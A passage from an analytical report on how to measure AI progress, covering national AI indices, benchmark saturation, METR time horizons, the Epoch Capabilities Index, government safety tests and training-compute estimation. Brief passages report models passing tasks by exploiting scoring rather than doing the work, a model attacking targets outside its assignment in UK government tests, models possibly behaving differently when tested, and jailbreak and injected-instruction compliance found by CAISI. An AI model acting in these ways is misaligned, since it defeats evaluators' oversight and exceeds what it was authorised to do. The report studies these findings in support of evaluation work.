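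The structure of an index can also create unintended weights. Each component of the OECD's index has sub-components, which contain one or more indicators. In any index built like this, equal weights at every level make an indicator count for more when it is the only one in its sub-component. If one sub-component has a single indicator and another in the same component has four, the single indicator counts four times as much as each of the others.

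The OECD states on its website that the index is not intended as a country ranking and does not measure overall readiness for AI. It also advises caution when comparing years, because the indicators and data may change. This makes the index less useful for monitoring. To see whether a country has improved, an official would need the earlier year recalculated with the new indicators, or would have to follow individual indicators whose definitions have stayed the same.

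The index also came too late to inform the 2024 review of the principles, which the earlier project description listed as one of its aims. The OECD published it almost two years after the update. Some of the delay came from consultation. The expert group met eight times over two years, and the project team presented its methods and results to the OECD's working party on AI governance five times. Governments are more likely to accept a score if they have discussed the method behind it. Consultation also gives them more chances to object to indicators on which they expect to do badly, although there is no evidence that any objected for this reason.

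### Three other indices

Stanford's tool measures the size and liveliness of a country's AI sector. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes an edition that uses 2023 data to compare 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars, with weights set by a panel of experts. The United States came first by a wide margin, followed by China and Britain. TechRepublic's *Stanford Report* lists India fourth and the United Arab Emirates fifth. Users can change the settings and compare countries per capita, which helps small countries such as Singapore.

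The British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which assesses whether governments could use AI in public services. The Global Index on Responsible AI is based on human rights and tracks governments' commitments and their capacity to meet them, across three pillars and 19 themes.

| Index | What raises a country's score | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI Index | Policies and conditions that match the OECD's recommendations | OECD members |
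| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Research, private investment, patents, notable models | 36 |
| Government AI Readiness Index | A public administration able to put AI to use | Over 180 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Commitments and capacity to protect human rights | 120 to 138 |

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, measured how closely country AI indices agree by calculating the correlations between them. A correlation of 1 means that two indices line up perfectly, and 0 means that a country's score on one does not help predict its score on the other. The average correlation across five indices was 0.47, so a typical index accounts for about 22% of the variation in another. Adding two more indices, including the Global Index on Responsible AI, lowered the average to 0.33.

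These averages somewhat overstate the disagreement. One of the five indices was the OECD's older Going Digital framework, which isn't about AI and correlated at only 0.05 with a ranking by the British publisher Tortoise Media. The indices also cover different countries. Indices with similar aims agree well. Stanford's tool and Tortoise's ranking, which both measure how much a country's AI sector is thriving, correlate at 0.88. The Readiness Index and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, whose scores both depend heavily on competent institutions, correlate at 0.93.

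Scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford's tool correlate at −0.44, so countries with more AI activity tended to score lower on responsible AI. This is weak evidence that the two goals conflict. At most 36 countries appear in both indices, and the United States leads Stanford's scores by so much that one or two countries could account for much of the result.

### Why a country's rank changes

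China ranks second in both Stanford's tool and Tortoise's ranking but much lower in the Readiness Index and the IMF's index. Levy Yeyati suggests gaps in openness or in the visibility of China's research as the cause. Low visibility is hard to reconcile with China's high rank in Stanford's tool, where research counts for a lot. A simpler explanation is that the indices measure different things. A country's score in Stanford's tool rises with the models, papers and patents it produces, and China produces a great many. Its score in the IMF's index rises with social protection, labour-market flexibility and adaptable regulation, which do not depend on how many models it produces.

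Estonia has the opposite profile, ranking fifth in the IMF's index and 32nd in Tortoise's. Its government has working digital services, but Tortoise scores countries on start-ups, talent and commercial activity, and a country of about 1.4 million people probably has too little of these to rank higher. Levy Yeyati reads the gap as a sign of possible economic vulnerability. That seems unlikely, since the IMF's index is the one designed to measure how well a country would cope with disruption.

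India's ranks vary the most of the five countries he singles out, with 61 places between its best and worst across the seven indices. India came fourth in Stanford's tool, so its worst rank must be between 62nd and 65th. Size is again the most likely reason for the gap. A population of 1.4 billion produces large totals, but it doesn't raise the share of people with a good internet connection or a secure job.

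Even the United States, whose ranks vary by only four places across the seven indices, does much worse on some single indicators. Etzioni points out in *AI's annual physical surfaces one big surprise* that the 2026 AI Index report ranks the country 23 places behind the United Arab Emirates in AI adoption. The American lead in building AI is therefore a poor guide to whether the country's citizens use it.

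### Indicators for a single country's strategy

A government can also measure itself against its own plan. Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, while advising on the revision of Brazil's strategy. They started with 56 indicators from a Brazilian research centre and selected 13 countries for comparison, then dropped South Africa because it had no formal strategy.

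They counted how many of the strategies used each indicator and treated the count as a first measure of relevance. Then they read the strategies that relied most on numbers to find indicators missing from the Brazilian list, and considered which ones Brazil could feasibly collect, which left thirty. Finally, they marked whether each indicator matched each of the nine themes in Brazil's strategy. The government can't easily check progress on a theme with few matches, and a common indicator that matches no theme may point to something the strategy overlooks.

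The method is cheap and easy to repeat, but it uses an indicator's popularity as a proxy for its relevance. Other governments may use an indicator because the data are easy to get, and a country that copies them will overlook the same things they do.

Pelissari and colleagues also report that most national AI strategies are aspirational and include no plan for tracking progress. Few governments have set measurable targets or milestones. Within the EU, only Finland, France and Hungary had defined indicators for judging the results of their policies, though this count comes from an earlier publication and more countries may have done so since. Outside the EU, Pelissari and colleagues name Canada and South Korea. Argentina's 2019 plan defined more than 70 indicators for its 79 actions, so a lack of ideas isn't always the obstacle. A government that wants to show progress but has no targets of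 its own is likely to use someone else's ranking.

### How governments use rankings

An index attracts more attention than a list of 28 indicators. South Korea's science ministry publicised its third place in notable models and its first place in patents per head. The Spanish government's *Atlas de la IA en España* (2026), a review of the country's AI sector, credits public policy for Spain's strong positions in the rankings. Officials can also use a ranking to find a similar country that does better and study how, and they can cite a poor result to argue for money or reform.

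There is little evidence that this pressure improves policy. Spain's claim shows why such an effect is hard to establish, because a country's rank depends on other countries' results and the index makers' choices as well as its own government's actions.

At least one government has clearly adopted a rank as a goal. Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI, as Levy Yeyati notes, aims to place the country among the top 15 in AI. He argues that governments "invest for the index", funding whatever raises their score instead of what their citizens need. Publishing a strategy is the least expensive way to do this. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2024) treats new strategies from lower-income countries as a hint of momentum, while Levy Yeyati reports that several Latin American governments published theirs, often in English, to be seen in such indices, even when the strategies had negligible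 budgets. He calls that evidence anecdotal. His other examples, such as the EU regulating AI partly because some indices reward it, are weaker still, since the EU had many other reasons to regulate.

Precise scores also hide how much a ranking depends on its makers' judgement. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) gives China 96.0 points, South Korea 94.2 and Sweden 92.5. The United States, which leads Stanford's tool, is not in the top eight because the index's makers chose to rank the strength of a country's AI economy instead of its AI capability.

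Levy Yeyati adds that the indices undervalue Latin America because they overlook informal innovation and work documented in Spanish or Portuguese. That is plausible, but the region also trails the rest of the world in the Global Index on Responsible AI, with 19 points to 24, and a shortage of patents can't explain that. He accepts that bias may exaggerate the gap but doesn't create it. His figures also need checking. His sample for the Readiness Index has 58 countries from Latin America and the Caribbean and 306 from elsewhere. That is far more countries than exist, so the sample must contain repeated entries. He also writes that Stanford's tool covers no Latin American country, yet he reports a regression estimate for the region on that tool, which would be impossible if that were true.

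Levy Yeyati's alternative is an adaptive index. Every country would report on the same foundations, such as digital infrastructure and skills, and then choose a track that fits its priorities, for example innovation or social resilience. Uruguay could get credit for its digital public services without having to compete on patents. However, scores from different tracks wouldn't be comparable, and a government could pick the track on which it already does well. Levy Yeyati proposes a 12-month pilot run by three regional institutions, including the Inter-American Development Bank, with which he is affiliated.

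## Testing what AI models can do

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool counts the notable models that a country's developers release, but it doesn't measure what those models can do. To find that out, researchers have to give the models tasks and score the results. A monitoring body also needs to compare this month's scores with last year's, which is difficult because models improve so quickly that most tests soon become too easy.

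### How quickly benchmarks saturate

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe how much the best scores rose during 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from experts in more than 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5% to about 25%. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, it rose from about 10% to about 25%.

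When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch AI published an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors as the whole benchmark, and every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would still have scored 58% on the old set, so the corrections can't explain why the best model in 2025 scored only 5%.

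A benchmark gives the most information about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off this creates for designers. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark separates models well near that level and poorly everywhere else. If the difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a wider range of ability but has few questions at each level, so the scores are noisy. More questions would help in both cases, but writing and checking them takes work.

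### Errors in tests and differences in set-up

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests that decide whether a solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI staff had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, and an analyst who saw scores level off there could wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

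The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates scores. The two faults bias scores in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the model its task, gives it tools and manages what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The first score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the second is closer to what a well-equipped customer could get. Plotting the first score one month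 and the second the next would show a large improvement even though the model hadn't changed.

Companies' own comparisons need the same scrutiny. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model had scores for all 122 tasks, while Anthropic's had scores for only 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. Those nine tasks are 7% of the test, enough to matter for a 5.5-point lead.

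### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tries to avoid benchmarks' short useful life by measuring models in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. This measure has no maximum, so researchers can in principle keep using it for more capable models by adding longer tasks.

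Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. A computer can score every task.

The researchers then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They collected more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human timings and estimated the length themselves.

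The timings exclude failed human attempts. On the longer tasks, the professionals failed 272 of 558 attempts, or 49%. A 50% success rate for an AI model is therefore a stricter standard than it sounds, although some people may have given up on tasks they could have finished.

Next, METR's staff give the model tools and run it several times on each task, up to a limit on time and tokens. They look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the work, and rescore them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

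Finally, they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's predicted chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. The method uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from four to eight.

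### A worked example

METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, show how much the curve adds to the headline number. On the original tasks the model had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and a 50% rate means even odds, so the slope is

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.585$$

A doubling of task length adds $\ln 2$, or 0.693, to the logarithm. The slope per doubling is therefore $0.585 \times 0.693 \approx 0.405$, or about 0.41. Since $e^{0.405}$ is about 1.5, each doubling of task length divides the model's odds of success by 1.5. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than 289 minutes, which gives a predicted success rate of

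$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.405 \times 2.27}} \approx 0.71$$

The same curve implies that a model with a horizon of nearly five hours would fail about 30% of tasks that take a person one hour, but complete about 43% of tasks that take a person eight hours.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If a model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a half-life implies, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the published figure. Part of the difference probably comes from METR's curve fitting. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve, lowering the 80% horizon and raising the 50% one.

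A 50% success rate can be an average of tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so for many tasks trying again won't help.

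The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for the company's o3 in 2025.

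In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with a new one of 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both suites, and these times depend on where the trend starts.

| Models released since | Original suite | New suite | Yearly growth at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
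| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the figure for 2019 on the new suite combines old and new estimates. Changing the tasks made recent progress look faster because it lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Officials who quote a doubling time should therefore say which suite and starting year it comes from.

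On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its time horizon calculation. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made all the curves too flat and raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The January doubling times and the Opus 4.5 figures predate the correction.

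Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single model's horizon. If a suite contains easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the rate of growth may still be about right. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result means that equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability.

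### Why long horizons are unreliable

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. The new suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, none longer than 30 hours, and METR has human timings for just five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, about twice that of the previous leader. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The model solved some of the suite's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its ability.

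The estimate also changes when researchers make different but reasonable choices. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Other ways of fitting the curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In one experiment, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved Opus 4.6's record but lowered its horizon to 9 hours, because the curve was no longer fitted to a few failures on easy tasks.

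Errors in the timings add further uncertainty. METR reckons that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length someone overestimated, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably too long. METR roughly corrects for this by cutting them by about 30%, but it can't rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

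On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are longer than 16 hours, so any higher estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR published an updated time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for the period since 2024. The difference isn't good evidence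 of a slowdown, because METR changed the tasks again.

The models did worse when the task required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it easier to train models on work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, so a test suite made only of such tasks will tend to overstate what models can do on other work.

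### Time horizons and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are artificial and that the human timings come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Kwa and colleagues concede much of the first objection, acknowledging that their tasks involve no cooperation with others, that mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and that models did worse on the "messier" tasks in the suite. But performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates. This suggests that unrealistic tasks distort the level of the horizon more than its growth, at least within the range of messiness that METR tested.

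Time horizons depend heavily on which people are timed. When METR timed people fixing problems in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. METR's horizons are closer to the contractors' times, so an employer who takes an eight-hour horizon to mean a day's work by an experienced employee will probably overestimate what the model can do.

OpenAI's records of its own research offer a check. Its agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. These results may be compatible with a horizon of a working week, though they look much worse, because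 at METR's ratios a task that takes three hours for someone who knows the project would take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the gap is also widening. He finds that the horizon on the company's real tasks, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. The success rate he chose matters. If each group of tasks is placed at its geometric midpoint, logistic curves through OpenAI's March and autumn figures show the 50% horizon rising from about 50 minutes to about 2.2 hours, and the 80% horizon rising from about 13 minutes to about 16. On this rough calculation, the agents became much more likely to complete a long task but remained almost as unreliable on short ones. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to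 agents, which would affect both sets of figures.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes another approach to saturation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that an old model and a new one can have comparable values even if they never took the same test. Each model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. The predicted score is

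$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting, which has an index value of about 142, scored 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

The scale is possible because the benchmarks have models in common. If models A and B took one benchmark, and B and C took another, B's results connect the two. Epoch AI calculates the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

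On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. Another ten points of capability would raise the score only to 98%. A saturated benchmark is therefore a poor measure of further progress, even when models are improving as fast as before.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, they would take about 19 months to go from 10% to 90% on the benchmark in this example. They would take about a year with a slope of 0.3 and about three years with a slope of 0.1, which matches the usual life of a benchmark.

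OpenAI's own version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reported. METR found a larger difference when it studied Anthropic from the inside in November 2026. It found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, Zvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress, but the evidence for acceleration became stronger once METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. A monitoring body that tests only public models could therefore miss a change in the rate of progress until the newer models go on sale. Outsiders can't fully check METR's finding because important passages of the published report are redacted.

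The index has no natural unit. Adding ten points to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. A person who knows nothing about the chart can understand a time horizon of two hours, but not an index value of 150. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the tradeoff for combining so many benchmarks.

A single number also hides uneven abilities. Two models can have the same index value even if one is better at mathematics and the other at coding, so a government worried about cyberattacks needs separate results for cyber tasks. Work that the benchmarks leave out has no effect on the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

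### The OECD's levels of human ability

The OECD tries to help officials understand AI test results by comparing AI with human abilities. It argues that benchmark results alone are unclear to people outside the field, and that even researchers can't easily tell what they imply about real tasks. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025 after five years of work, cover nine abilities. Three concern the physical world: vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. The other six are language, social skills, creativity, problem solving, learning and memory, and critical thinking, which includes awareness of one's own reasoning.

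Each ability has a scale of five levels, each with a description, and the fifth means full human equivalence. Experts decide which level the available evidence supports. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them. The first ratings placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

A ministry planning school curricula may find these descriptions more useful than an index value because it can compare them with what a job requires. They also cover abilities that METR's tasks barely test, such as handling objects and understanding other people. However, good benchmarks often don't exist for the higher levels, as the OECD acknowledges, so the experts have to rely more on their own judgement for the ratings that matter most. Because the scale has only five levels, models can also improve a great deal without reaching a new one.

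The ratings are already out of date. *From PISA to AI*, a paper by members of the project, described them as a beta version that needed updating to reflect the systems of 2025, and promised new scales in early 2026. The OECD doesn't appear to have published these by November. The best models have gained nearly 30 points on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. It's unclear how many of the nine ratings would now be higher, and with only one set of ratings, the indicators can't yet be used to track progress.

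### Tests by the British and American governments

Government testers focus on abilities that could threaten public safety. The UK's AI Security Institute sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, so it can track progress at each level. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed apprentice-level tasks about 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Mythos Preview later scored 73% on expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience.

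Separate tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so the institute also builds simulated company networks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The successes show that the attack is possible, but the estimated rate is too imprecise to use as a point on a trend line.

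The institute also examines what models do without being asked. In September 2026 it reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack through a supplier's software on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so these rates may not apply to ordinary use.

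The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks for its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.

CAISI found a larger difference in safeguards. Its testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In another test, agents running on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from a user's task.

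Developers in both countries have since released much stronger models. CAISI would have to repeat the comparison on current models to find out whether the gap in ability has narrowed, and some of its 19 benchmarks may now be too easy to show a difference between them.

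## Counting chips, computing power, money and research

Some of what goes into a model is visible long before the model exists and can be tested. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a monitoring body can watch one being built well before a developer trains a model there.

Tracking inputs also shows who controls development. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, reports that companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so private firms made many of the decisions about safeguards and release. At several steps of the supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia designs most AI chips.

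### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). When a developer doesn't publish the figure, Epoch AI estimates it using one of two methods, which its *Estimation* explains.

The first method counts the operations. For most language models,

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

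Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six. An invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

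The second method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the training time in seconds. If the same model trained for 60 days on 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and the chips achieved 40% of their peak, the result is

$$16{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (60 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

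The two estimates agree to within about 8%. In practice, the share of peak speed achieved, 40% here, is often a guess. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, which would put this model between $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ and $4.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. In one analysis, Epoch AI had estimates of this share for only 22 models. Its researchers prefer to count operations when they have enough information.

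Counting operations can also overestimate training compute. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. If the invented model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the first estimate.

### When developers publish nothing

The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave the size of each layer, the amount of text in each training step and the number of steps. Epoch AI uses these figures to calculate that training took about $7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of training.

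They grade each record by its likely error. They expect 90% of "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. They grade GPT-4's figure as speculative. If a speculative estimate is $10^{26}$ FLOP, the true figure probably lies between about $3 \times 10^{24}$ and $3 \times 10^{27}$, so the estimate can't show which of two rival companies used more.

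Analysts estimating the training compute of a closed model from 2025 or 2026 may have only its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI's researchers fit a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute they know, then find the compute that matches the new model's score. When they applied this method to leading language models from 2024, they used only comparison models trained about as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more efficiently. The method needs new comparison models whenever training methods improve, but the closed models that would be most useful have no published compute figures. The estimates are also useless for studying how compute affects benchmark scores, because they are derived from those scores.

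Hardware can at least set an upper limit on the computation used to train a model. The US developer xAI's Colossus system had a peak speed of $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP per second in March 2025. If xAI had used all of it for 100 days at 40% of peak, it could have trained a model with about $7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. But a developer may use several sites for one model, or only part of one site. Training computation is easier to estimate for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and count their parameters, so only the amount of training text remains uncertain.

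### What Pilz and colleagues found about AI supercomputers

A large computer system is harder to keep secret than the details of a training run. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on such systems from company announcements, web searches, Epoch AI's records of notable models, and the Top500, a list of supercomputers that relies on voluntary submissions. They included a system if it had chips suited to AI training, stood on a single campus and, when it first ran, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system. They analysed 470 of their 825 entries after removing planned systems, possible duplicates, and systems that were too small or too uncertain.

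The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and early 2025, doubling every nine months. This growth came about equally from more chips and better chips, with each factor growing 1.6 times a year. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs grew 1.9 times a year. By March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts and had cost an estimated 7 billion dollars.

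Companies' share of the total performance in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, as governments and universities fell behind. The largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of Colossus's performance.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varies by company and type of chip. The dataset includes about 43% of Meta's capacity, 20% of Microsoft's and none of Apple's. It covers less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China.

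The growth rates are probably more reliable than the totals because they depend only on the leading systems, which companies have more reason to publicise. But the data on leading systems also have gaps. Pilz and colleagues could match only about half of the 25 largest training runs to a system.

### Where the figure of 75% came from

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in its summary that the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China for 15%. The main text more carefully describes these as the "500 largest-known" clusters in 2025. UN News (2026) repeated the summary's version. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026) added the two shares and described the total as about 90% of the compute that trains the most capable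 systems.

The numbers match those of Pilz and colleagues, who are almost certainly the original source. They described their dataset as covering 500 AI supercomputers, but they did not rank the world's top 500. The 75% is the American share of the combined performance of the systems they found and included, as of March 2025. Many of those systems also run models for customers, so the data don't show who does 90% of frontier training.

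How far low coverage distorts the shares depends on whether it is equally low everywhere. China's true share is

$$15\% \times \frac{\text{coverage of the world}}{\text{coverage of China}}$$

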